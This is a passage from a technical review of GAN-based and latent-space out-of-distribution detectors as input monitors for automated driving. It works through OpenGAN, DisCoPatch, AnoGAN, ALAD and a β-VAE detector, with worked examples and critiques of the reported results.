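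Lunz and colleagues add that other critics can also be optimal. Suppose the real data are points on a horizontal line, and the false data are the same points raised by 0.3. One critic scores each point by its distance from the line, and another by its height above the line. Both give a gap of 0.3 between the real and false data. For a new point 4 units below the line, the first critic outputs 4 and the second outputs −4. Lower scores mean more real, so the second critic scores this outlier as more real than the real data. The second critic would not be optimal if there were false data on both sides of the line.

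### Do camera frames meet the conditions?

The first assumption is only roughly true of camera frames. Street scenes occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but sensor noise moves every frame slightly off any thin surface. In a frame with 6.2 million values, noise of two brightness levels out of 255 per value moves the frame a Euclidean distance of about 5,000. A deer of 60 by 80 pixels that changes each value it covers by 50 levels moves the frame 6,000, only slightly more than the noise does. Fog that changes every value by 10 levels moves it about 25,000.

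Even a perfect measure of distance to the manifold could therefore rate light fog as far more unfamiliar than a deer. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) makes the related argument that pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance is a poor basis for comparing images. Some detectors instead measure distances between a network's internal activations.

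The second assumption suits noisy copies of clean images much better than generated frames. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) explains this assumption as a requirement that the noise be low compared with the curvature of the manifold. A generator starts from random codes, so nothing ties these frames to particular recordings or ensures that they cover all kinds of scenes in the right proportions.

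If the recordings include night scenes but the generator produces only daytime frames because of mode collapse, the critic widens the gap between the average scores of generated and real data by scoring daytime frames as far above night frames as the constraint allows. Real daytime frames then get high scores even though their distance to the manifold is zero. A perfect generator meets the second assumption but makes the theorem useless, because real and generated data then have the same average score under every critic. All critics are therefore optimal, including one that outputs zero for everything.

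Lunz and colleagues also assume a fully trained critic. According to Stanczuk and colleagues, nobody can compute such a critic exactly, because developers have only finite samples and cannot search all functions that obey the Lipschitz constraint. They conclude that the training loss of a Wasserstein GAN is not a meaningful approximation of the Wasserstein distance. This conclusion concerns whole distributions. A critic could get the distance between them wrong and still rank individual frames usefully. *Quantum Gated Recurrent GAN with Gaussian Uncertainty for Network Anomaly Detection* (2025) relies on this possibility by adding a rescaled critic score to a reconstruction error.

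Developers commonly enforce the Lipschitz constraint with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows when the critic's output changes too steeply. Lunz and colleagues used this form:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|-1)_+^2\big]$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient, whose length gives the steepest rate of change at $x$, and the plus sign means that only lengths above 1 count. The average runs over points on straight lines between real and false examples. Lunz and colleagues found that the critic satisfied the constraint up to a small error in their experiments. But a frame with a deer may lie far from all these lines, where the penalty doesn't apply. *Convex Latent-Optimized Adversarial Regularizers for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2023) describes a similar weakness in the original use, where the critic measures distance for the noisy images the algorithm starts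 with but may not do so for the partly cleaned images that follow.

Some networks obey the 1-Lipschitz constraint everywhere because of how their layers are built. A monitor that uses such a network as its critic could prove that a frame is far from the training data in pixel terms. If no training frame scores above 2 and a new frame scores 7, the new frame is at least 5 units away from every training frame. A low score does not prove that a frame is close, because a 1-Lipschitz function can greatly underestimate the true distance, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) points out.

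*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for such networks. With a suitable loss, the network learns the distance to the boundary of the training data, with opposite signs inside and outside, up to a small fixed margin. This requires false data that fill the rest of the space of possible images, except for a narrow gap around the real data. Uniform random images approximate this in theory, but in practice each sample covers so little of the space that the trained network varies greatly from one sample to the next. Béthune and colleagues therefore repeatedly move the false images towards the current boundary during training.

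Volkswagen gives no formula for its distance, so a developer could build the monitor with a critic of this kind. A standard generator would still not produce the required false data, because it is not trained to cover the space around the recordings.

### Ten discriminators for handwritten digits

Smutny (2025) tested discriminators that, like Volkswagen's, produce the score without an encoder or generator. The aim was to find mislabelled or manipulated images before they enter a training set. Smutny used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and trained a separate GAN for each digit on 1,000 images. With such small images, the experiment cannot measure how often a monitor would fail on the road, but it can test whether ordinary GAN training reliably gives unfamiliar data a worse score.

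The discriminators output a number with no upper or lower limit, which is higher for images that look more real. Smutny did not use the usual conversion to a probability because the converted output was often 0.99 for most images, whether or not they showed the right digit.

In one test, Smutny added artificial patterns to images of the correct digit and set the threshold at the average score of unaltered images. At a pattern strength of 0.3, every discriminator flagged all the altered images. But if the scores are spread evenly around their average, this threshold also flags about half of the unaltered images.

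The other test gave each discriminator 500 images of the digit it had trained on and 4,500 images of other digits. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated zeros from the other digits. The discriminator for 5 separated fives less clearly, which was the most common result across the ten digits.

The discriminator for the digit 4 gave images of 1s and 9s higher scores than real 4s. Any threshold that accepted most of the real 4s would accept an even larger share of the 1s and 9s, so the AUROC for telling these digits from 4s would be below 0.5, worse than guessing.

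Both 1s and 9s scored higher than the 4s, which similarity alone doesn't easily explain, even though handwritten 9s often resemble 4s. The generator for 4 may have mostly produced flawed 4s, with broken or smeared strokes. The discriminator would then have learned to reject those flaws, which a cleanly written 1 or 9 doesn't have. It may also be that neither the training images nor the fakes contained anything like a 1, in which case training never determined the score for 1s.

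## Training the generator so that the discriminator can detect unfamiliar data

An ordinary GAN trains its discriminator to distinguish training data from the generator's imitations of it. These imitations may include nothing that resembles an unfamiliar object, such as a deer. They also become less useful as they improve, because perfect imitations make the discriminator uninformative. Most remedies change the fake data or add real examples of unfamiliar data. Others change the discriminator's input or which version of the discriminator developers keep.

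### False data close to the training data

*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee et al., 2017) uses a small example to show why the position of the false data matters. The detector is a classifier trained to be uncertain about false data. The training data were two classes of points in a plane. With 100 false points spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident near the training data. With 100 false points in a square 40 units wide, it was confident nowhere in the larger square except on the training data.

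The smaller square holds about six times as many false points per unit of area. Lee and colleagues expect that enough extra points would make the larger square work too, but the space of possible images is far too big to fill this way. False data are therefore most useful just outside the training distribution.

The false data also has to surround the in-distribution data. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used pictures of house numbers as false data. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the in-distribution data. The detection rate for house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the rate for another set of photographs, TinyImageNet, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. When they swapped the roles and used CIFAR-10 as false data for a house-number classifier, the classifier detected at least 99.9% of every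 kind of OOD data they tried. House numbers probably differ from the CIFAR-10 photographs in too few ways to teach a classifier much about other outliers.

### Generators guided by a classifier

Lee and colleagues designed a GAN to produce false data at the edge of the training distribution. Their classifier minimises this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\ln P(y|x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P(\cdot|x))\big]$$

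The first term rewards correct answers on the training data. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, applies to false data. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities $P$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability. For the four-class classifier that gave "car" about 97%, the divergence is about 2.4. It would be zero if the classifier gave every class 25%.

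The GAN uses the same measure:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P(\cdot|x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

The first term pushes the generator towards images that leave the classifier uncertain, and the usual GAN terms keep those images close to the training data. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the discriminator to separate the training data from the generated data.
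2. Adjust the generator so that its data fool the discriminator and leave the classifier uncertain.
3. Adjust the classifier to label the training data correctly and to be uncertain about the generated data.

For a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the detection rate for LSUN, a set of scene photographs, from 14.0% to 39.1%, which still left about six in ten outliers undetected. For a network trained on house numbers, the rate rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. The threshold again accepted 95% of the in-distribution data.

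Lee and colleagues state that the training must converge because every step lowers the objective. But the discriminator's step raises it, so this argument doesn't rule out the oscillation common in GANs.

The classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable measure of whether data is unfamiliar. If the classifier confidently labels a deer as a car, the first term steers the generator away from deer, so the classifier isn't trained to correct the mistake. The method works best where the classifier is already somewhat uncertain. Nitsch and colleagues later used a boundary-generating loss on driving data.

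A developer could add the same term to Volkswagen's input GAN, using the AI module's class probabilities. The input discriminator would then depend on the AI module and might need retraining whenever the module changed.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, replaced the GAN's generator with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. They begin with a text prompt for a familiar class and use a trained classifier to push the image away from the training data along the way. One form of guidance raises the classifier's energy, calculated from its raw scores $s_k$:

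$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

For raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the energy is about −6.0. Subtracting 10 from every score raises the energy to about 4.0, so energy, unlike softmax, shows when all classes fit badly. The other form of guidance increases the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example in the classifier's feature space, the space of its internal activations.

Gao and colleagues found that the images are too similar to the training data when the push is weak and too easy to reject when it is strong, so they combined images from 25 settings. They used these images to train the classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, and they report better detection than with earlier synthetic outliers.

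Volkswagen's design could use such images as false data for a discriminator, since it also allows sources of false data that have no trainable weights. A large diffusion model could produce deer because it has learned from many more pictures than a carmaker's recordings contain. But the classifier still guides the image generation, and a deer that gets high raw scores as a car has low energy.

The detector by Gao and colleagues also has a practical problem in a car. It combines energy and feature distance, and weights them by comparing a whole set of test images with familiar ones. A car receives frames one at a time, so it would have to collect many before it could calculate the weights.

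### OpenGAN's real outliers

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, trained a discriminator on the usual two kinds of data and on real outliers as well. The objective has three terms:

$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ln(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The weight $\lambda_o$ controls the influence of the real outliers, and $\lambda_G$ controls the influence of the generated data. If $\lambda_G$ is zero, the discriminator is an ordinary classifier that separates training data from known outliers. If $\lambda_o$ is zero, the method is an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0.

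The calculation for an ordinary discriminator extends to this objective. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the real outliers, the best discriminator is:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+\lambda_o\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+\lambda_G\,p_g(x)}$$

Suppose the generator is perfect, $\lambda_o$ is 1 and $\lambda_G$ is 0.2. Familiar data that never occur among the outliers get a score of 1/1.2, or about 0.83, while outliers that never occur in the training data get zero. The real outliers therefore keep the discriminator useful even when the fakes are perfect. But the formula is still undefined for a deer that resembles none of the real outliers.

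### Choosing which discriminator to keep

Kong and Ramanan saved ordinary GAN discriminators at different points during training and tested each saved version on real outliers. The best version usually came from the middle of training. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error was a reliable choice.

In OpenGAN, how well a discriminator rejected fakes did not correlate with how well it rejected real outliers. OpenGAN therefore selected the discriminator version that performed best on a validation set of familiar data and real outliers. OpenGAN-0 does not train on these outliers but needs them to select the discriminator.

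According to the paper, late versions fail because the discriminator approaches the theoretical equilibrium, where it can no longer tell fakes from real data, or because GAN training is unstable. Instability fits the experiments better, because the discriminators still rejected the fakes easily. They had probably learned flaws in the fakes that real outliers don't share, as may have happened with Smutny's discriminator for the digit 4.

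Training on real outliers seems to make selecting a version less critical. In one experiment by Kong and Ramanan, the last version of full OpenGAN and a selected version of OpenGAN-0 both had an average AUROC of 0.984.

Developers using Volkswagen's design would not need outliers to train the discriminators, but they would still need some to decide when to stop training, which removes part of the expected saving. Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could badly damage detection, so a team that repeated their method with other outliers might get quite different results.

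### Features instead of pixels

Kong and Ramanan also trained GANs on the internal activations of an existing classifier. The generator produces artificial lists of activations, called features, so it does not need to produce realistic images. For the first test, they divided the classes of each dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones. They used six familiar and four unfamiliar classes for each of the three smaller datasets, and 20 familiar and 180 unfamiliar classes for TinyImageNet. The AUROC values below are for OpenGAN-0, averaged over five random divisions.

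| Dataset | Discriminator on pixels | Discriminator on features |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 0.795 | 0.907 |

Features reduce the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 12% to about 1% on SVHN but make almost no difference on CIFAR. These values are probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper describes using the validation set both to choose the discriminator and to report its score.

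A second test avoids this problem by using different datasets for selection and testing. All 200 classes of TinyImageNet were familiar, and the outliers came from CIFAR, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. A pixel discriminator selected with CIFAR images reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the house numbers in SVHN but only 0.550 on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The feature version reached 0.997 on MNIST, and its lowest score for any combination of datasets was 0.934. A simple pixel classifier trained on CIFAR outliers, without a generator, scored 0.101 on MNIST, far worse than guessing.

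Distinguishing street scenes or digits from TinyImageNet photographs is easier than finding one strange object in a familiar street. The test shows that the selected discriminator can detect outliers from another source, but not that it would detect an object such as a mattress on a motorway.

Kong and Ramanan also compared ways of scoring with a BiGAN, a GAN that includes an encoder. On SVHN pixels, the discriminator's output had an AUROC of 0.880, and the image reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.822. With features instead of pixels, the AUROCs were 0.993 and 0.976. These results support Volkswagen's choice to use the discriminator's output directly, at least when developers can use real outliers to select the discriminator.

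A feature discriminator adds little to the computing load. Kong and Ramanan's discriminator is about 2 MB and runs on top of HRNet, a 250 MB network that assigns a class to every pixel. But a discriminator trained on the AI module's features works only with that module, so developers would have to retrain it after changing the module.

### Street scenes from Cityscapes

The Cityscapes dataset allows a test closer to driving. HRNet sorts each pixel into one of 19 classes, but the dataset also contains labelled pixels outside those classes, such as bridges, pushchairs and the backs of traffic signs. Kong and Ramanan treated these pixels as outliers. They trained on 2,965 images, used 10 for validation and tested on 500. The AUROC measures how well each method separates the outlier pixels from those in the 19 classes.

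| Method | Real outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0 on pixels | No | 0.549 |
| OpenGAN-0 on features | No | 0.709 |
| Highest softmax probability | No | 0.721 |
| Classifier on features, without a generator | Yes | 0.861 |
| OpenGAN on features | Yes | 0.885 |

The method in the first row is the closest to Volkswagen's input monitor. It trains an ordinary GAN on camera images and keeps only the discriminator. The discriminator did little better than guessing, even though Kong and Ramanan had used real outliers to select it. They trained it on patches of 64 by 64 pixels because training on whole high-resolution images was difficult, so the result, though discouraging, doesn't rule out a better pixel discriminator.

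Using features helped, but OpenGAN-0 fell slightly short of the segmentation network's softmax confidence, which needs no extra network. Most of the improvement came from real outliers. Full OpenGAN reached an AUROC of 0.761 with outlier pixels from 10 images and 0.891 with 200. Using more than 200 images brought no clear gain. The generator contributed less, since removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.861.

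Even the best value may overstate how well the discriminator detects completely new objects. The outliers in training and testing came from the same dataset and often belonged to the same categories, so the discriminator had probably trained on other bridges, for example, before it had to detect one. However, Kong and Ramanan found at least one test object, a large street stall selling clothes, that had no close match in the training images.

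### An ankle exoskeleton that switches itself off

*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary GAN discriminator as a safety monitor for an ankle exoskeleton, which helps its wearer to walk but can cause a fall if it helps at the wrong moment. The monitor checks the movement sensors and should switch off the assistance when the wearer does something unfamiliar.

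The training data came from nine people walking and jogging. The distance score was $1-D(x)$, one of the two simple formulas that would fit Volkswagen's description. Three other people then performed familiar and unfamiliar movements, and the GAN's decisions were correct 89.4% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.929. Another monitor did better, with an accuracy of 96.1% and an AUROC of 0.993. Its distance score was the disagreement between seven networks that estimated the wearer's position in the walking cycle.

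About 80% of the test data were unfamiliar, so a monitor that flagged everything would have been about 80% accurate. Tourk and colleagues report a recall of 68.7% for the GAN and define recall as the share of unfamiliar data detected. That cannot be right, because missing 31% of the unfamiliar data would limit the accuracy to about 75%, which is lower than they report. The figures agree if recall refers to familiar data, in which case the GAN detected about 94% of the unfamiliar data and falsely flagged about 31% of the familiar data.

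This interpretation also fits the GAN's most obvious mistake. It flagged jogging as unfamiliar although the training data contained plenty of it. The equivalent in a car would be a monitor that regularly flagged an ordinary motorway as unfamiliar.

Tourk and colleagues found the GAN the hardest of their designs to tune. The discriminator often overpowered the generator, so they limited how sharply its output could change, updated it less often and used smaller steps. The GAN's performance depended strongly on such settings, which they chose using unfamiliar movements. Many of the movements it handled worst were not among those used for tuning. As with OpenGAN, the detector was trained only on familiar data, but its development still relied on unfamiliar data.

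The walking-cycle networks performed worse outdoors, where their AUROC fell to 0.818 with three new people. Tourk and colleagues did not test the GAN there.

A GAN discriminator sometimes detects unfamiliar data about as well as the alternatives. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) found that a GAN discriminator was about as sensitive as a Bayesian neural network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. They used artificial images of only 40 by 40 pixels and created outliers by adding noise or superimposing other pictures. The Bayesian network could also perform the original task, so it did not need a second network for monitoring.

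### Combining many discriminators

Two GANs trained on the same data can learn different boundaries, so one discriminator may detect outliers that another misses. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* tested groups of 30 and 60 discriminators on simulated data from a drug factory. A group flagged the data if at least one of its discriminators did.

Each discriminator flagged data whose scores were unusually low or unusually high for normal data. This could help detect outliers that look "more real" than the training data, like the 1s and 9s that scored higher than Smutny's real 4s. Volkswagen's rules have a single threshold on each distance, so they would accept such data.

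False alarms can add up quickly under this rule. If 30 discriminators each had a false alarm rate of 1% and erred independently, the group's rate would be 26%. With 60 discriminators, it would be 45%. Discriminators trained on the same data probably share many mistakes, which would lower these figures, but each would still need a stricter threshold than if it were used alone.

The larger group did better in the factory test, raising the area under the curve from 0.280 to 0.350 when the generators used ordinary Gaussian codes. Perfect detection is 0.5 on this scale and guessing is 0.125, which matches an area calculated only for false alarm rates up to 50%. The values are therefore not comparable with a normal AUROC. Codes from a simulated quantum processor raised the result for 60 discriminators to 0.429, possibly because they made the false data more varied.

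These networks were small enough to train in under five minutes each on a laptop chip. Training 60 GANs on camera frames would take far more computation. A larger group also doesn't guarantee new kinds of false data, because every generator still learns to imitate the same recordings.

### DisCoPatch: comparing patches of one image

In 2025, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, in *DisCoPatch*, used a discriminator to detect subtle changes such as blur. Their generator is part of a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder that turns codes back into images. The decoder provides two kinds of false data: reconstructions of real patches and new patches made from random codes. The discriminator minimises:

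$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ln(1-D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\ln D(x)]$$

This pushes $D$ up for real patches and down for both kinds of false ones. The autoencoder has the opposite aim. Its loss is:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \omega_{\text{KL}}\,L_{\text{KL}} + \omega_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}[1-\ln D(x)] + \omega_{\text{gen}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[1-\ln D(x)]$$

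The first term measures the difference between a patch $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian, and the last two reward the generator for patches that fool the discriminator. The weights $\omega$ set the relative influence of the four terms.

The two kinds of false data have different flaws. Reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, like blurred photographs, while generated images often have errors that make fine detail too strong. A discriminator trained on both learns from these flaws how much fine detail a normal image should have.

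The other part of the method is batch normalisation. This is a common network layer that takes the values of one feature across a group of inputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Networks normally use fixed averages from training once they are in operation. DisCoPatch calculates the mean and standard deviation afresh, and its group consists of patches from a single image:

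1. Cut random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the image.
2. Run them through the discriminator together, normalising each feature over this group.
3. Average the patch scores to get one score for the image.

Suppose four patches give a feature the values 0, 0, 0 and 8. Normalisation turns them into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Halving every value would give the same result. If blur changed the values to 1, 2, 2 and 3, they would become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The layer removes the mean and scale of the values but keeps their pattern across the patches, so each patch's score depends on the other patches. Caetano and colleagues suggest that real and false images have different statistics of this kind, which a discriminator can learn to use.

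The DisCoPatch tests used ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 64 patches per image. For photographs of similar but new classes, DisCoPatch's AUROC averaged 0.950 over two datasets, compared with about 0.90 for the best competing detector. For corrupted versions of familiar photographs, its AUROC was 0.972 in the results table but 0.955 in the abstract, compared with 0.913 for the best competitor. Two larger detectors did slightly better on images that differed more strongly from the training data.

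The result for new classes is surprising because DisCoPatch never receives class labels. It may have learned something general about the content of ImageNet, but it might also detect differences in how the images in other datasets were processed or compressed. An image of a deer taken by the same camera as the training data would not have such differences.

DisCoPatch is about 25 MB. Caetano and colleagues report that it is up to 12 times faster than MOODv2 and up to 19 times faster than NNGuide, two competing detectors. With 16 patches, it still beat all competitors on similar new classes, and more than 64 patches brought no noticeable gain. These comparisons do not show whether it could process images from several cameras in real time on a car's computer.

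The patches would also have to change for driving. Caetano and colleagues used 256 by 256 pixel images. Shrinking a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame to that size would reduce the distant deer to about 8 by 19 pixels. At full resolution, 64 random patches would miss the deer completely in about 55% of frames. Covering the whole frame would take about 510 patches, and a high distance score from one or two of them would hardly change the average.

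## Measuring distance in a latent space

OpenGAN and DisCoPatch score data with the discriminator's output. Other detectors place each input in a space where similar data should lie close together and measure a distance there. The space can be a generator's latent space, an encoder's latent space or the feature space of a trained classifier. Volkswagen's design uses its latent spaces only during training.

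### Searching for the code of an image

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN to find signs of disease in scans of the retina. They trained an ordinary GAN on a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from healthy people's scans. The generator could then turn codes into healthy-looking patches, but a GAN has no built-in way to turn an image back into a code. AnoGAN therefore searches for one:

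1. Draw a random code $z$ and generate the image $G(z)$.
2. Calculate how much $G(z)$ differs from the new image $x$.
3. Adjust the code slightly, in the direction that reduces the difference. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then use the remaining difference as the distance score.

The difference has two parts:

$$L(z) = (1-\lambda)\sum|x-G(z)| + \lambda\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|$$

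The first sum compares pixel values. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the activations $f$ of a hidden layer in the discriminator. AnoGAN uses only these activations, not the discriminator's real-or-fake output.

Suppose a generator turns a single number $z$ into a two-pixel image with the values $(z, 2z)$, and the score counts only the pixel differences. The search can reproduce the image $(0.5, 1)$ perfectly with $z = 0.5$, so the score is 0. For the image $(2, 0)$, the best code is $z = 0$, which gives a score of 2.

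Schlegl and colleagues report that AnoGAN correctly identified images with fluid in the retina. The pixel differences also form a map of where an image departs from healthy tissue. In a road image, such a map could show where an unfamiliar object is.

The search is slow because every step runs the generator and part of the discriminator forwards and then backwards. If each search took 500 steps, the 510 or so patches that cover a full camera frame would need 255,000 steps. The search also starts from a random point, so two searches on the same frame can end at different codes and give different scores.

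### Replacing the search with an encoder

An encoder finds the code in a single pass. *GANetic Loss* describes one way to train the encoder, used in f-AnoGAN, a successor to AnoGAN. Developers first train the GAN and then the encoder, both on normal images.

f-AnoGAN builds on a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, according to *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024). Efficient-GAN, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers, also replaces AnoGAN's search with an encoder.

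A bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN, trains the encoder $E$ together with the other two networks. Its discriminator receives an image and a code as a pair, either a real image with the encoder's code or a random code with the generator's image:

$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x,E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1-D(G(z),z))]$$

If training reached its theoretical optimum, the two kinds of pairs would have the same distribution, and the generator would turn the code of a real image back into that image. In practice, training often doesn't reach this optimum, and the generator can reconstruct even familiar images inaccurately.

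Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, addressed this problem with a detector called ALAD, which adds two more discriminators. One compares the pair $(x, x)$ with $(x, G(E(x)))$, which pushes the networks to reproduce real images faithfully. The other does the same for codes. In operation, ALAD scores an image in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image $x$ into a code.
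2. The generator turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. The image-pair discriminator processes $(x, \hat{x})$ and $(x, x)$ separately.
4. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the activations in its last hidden layer:

$$A(x) = \| f(x,x) - f(x,\hat{x}) \|_1$$

Zenati and colleagues chose activations because images that look similar can have very different pixel values. They also rejected the discriminator's final output because it would be uninformative if the reconstructions were perfect, just as an ordinary discriminator's output is when the generator is perfect.

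ALAD needs one pass through the encoder, one through the generator and two through a discriminator. Zenati and colleagues report that it was several hundred times faster than AnoGAN. Volkswagen's input monitor would need even less computation, since it uses a single discriminator pass. The image tests for ALAD used house numbers and small photographs, and treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. They therefore did not test for unfamiliar objects within a larger scene.

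GANomaly, another detector from 2018, encodes the image, reconstructs it from the code and then encodes the reconstruction with a second encoder. The score is the distance between the two codes, so small pixel errors matter only if they change the code. Each image requires two encoder passes and one decoder pass.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar codes

None of these scores is guaranteed to be high for unfamiliar data, as the two-pixel generator shows. Suppose its training codes all lay between −1 and 1, and an encoder copies the first pixel value.

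| Image | Code | Reconstruction | Pixel difference | Is the code familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| (0.5, 9) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 8 | Yes |
| (3, 6) | 3 | (3, 6) | 0 | No |

The code does not depend on the feature that makes $(0.5, 9)$ unusual, so a detector that checks only the code misses this image, but the reconstruction error reveals it. The generator reconstructs $(3, 6)$ perfectly because its formula also works outside the training range, so only the code reveals that this image is an outlier. Comparing the codes of the image and its reconstruction, as GANomaly does, would miss both outliers if the two encoders worked alike.

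The networks need to reconstruct anomalies badly, but training on normal data alone does not ensure that they do. *Spot The Odd One Out* (2023) criticises ALAD for not taking this need into account. In practice, networks can reproduce many unfamiliar images because edges, textures and areas of even colour occur in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

Failing to reconstruct a small object can also add little to the total error. A reconstruction might be wrong by two brightness levels per value across the frame. If it also replaced the distant deer with tarmac, an error of 50 levels per value, the total would rise by less than 6%. A map of the errors would help if the monitor checked it for local peaks rather than only adding up the whole frame.

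### A variational autoencoder in a driving simulator

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a detector that uses only codes. It contains no GAN. A variational autoencoder describes an image with a set of latent variables, and its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each one. The detector measures how far each of these distributions is from a standard Gaussian and averages the results. For one variable, the divergence is:

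$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is 2. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is 0.

Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the autoencoder on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with limited ranges of rain and brightness. The autoencoder had 30 latent variables. They measured how much each variable's divergence changed between scenes with different rain or brightness, and kept the five most sensitive variables for detection.

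In operation, the detector compares each image's score with the scores of 2,000 familiar images. It combines the results over 20 consecutive images and raises a flag once enough evidence has built up. Some test scenes started in familiar conditions, then changed to heavier rain, higher brightness or both, and another showed an unfamiliar road.

The detector reached an F1-score of 97.0%, a measure that combines the detection rate with precision. Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for the two in their paper, but this doesn't affect the F1-score because it weights both equally.

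Single variables also indicated the cause. One responded to rain and another to brightness. Neither crossed its threshold on the unfamiliar road, although the detector as a whole flagged the road. A driving function could use this information to choose a response, such as relying more on radar in heavy rain.

Scoring took 74 milliseconds per image with the five selected variables and about 400 with all 30. The simulated camera delivered an image every 77 milliseconds, so only the five-variable version was fast enough. A detector based on reconstruction error was faster, at 53 milliseconds, but used more memory.

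The detector flagged a change after 12.6 images on average, or just under one second. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second, so it covered about half a metre in that time. At 50 km/h, it would have covered more than 13 metres.

The results are strongest for the conditions used to choose the variables. Rain and brightness change most of the image, and none of the scenes tested whether the detector would flag a single new object. In a small test with real photographs from the nuImages dataset, the detector accepted all 30 familiar images and flagged 65 of 70 unfamiliar ones. This test had a similar limit, because the unfamiliar images differed in lacking either traffic or pedestrians.

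The score also has a weakness in principle. If the encoder is certain that a variable has its average value, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the divergence is about 1.8. If it can extract no information from the image, it may output $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which gives 0. An almost blank image could therefore get a lower score than an ordinary street, and the detector could miss it because it flags only high scores.

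### Distances in a classifier's feature space

A trained classifier already turns each image into a feature vector, so a monitor can measure distances between these vectors without its own generator or encoder. Developers first run the training data through the classifier and calculate the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. In operation, the monitor can compare the feature vector $x$ of a new image with the mean of the predicted class.

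Cosine similarity measures whether the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(x,\mu_c) = \frac{x\cdot\mu_c}{\|x\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a feature vector $x$ and the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$ is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $1-\cos(x,\mu_c)$ can serve as a distance score. Suppose the features are the classifier's raw scores and the mean for cars is (6, 2, 1, 0), which softmax turns into about 97% for "car". The scores (−4, −8, −9, −10) give the same softmax output, but their cosine similarity to the mean is about −0.47, so the monitor can flag the object.

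Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. An object with the scores (3, 1, 0.5, 0), half the mean, has a similarity of 1 to the mean, although its softmax confidence falls to about 79%. Cosine similarity also does not account for how widely the training data vary in each direction.

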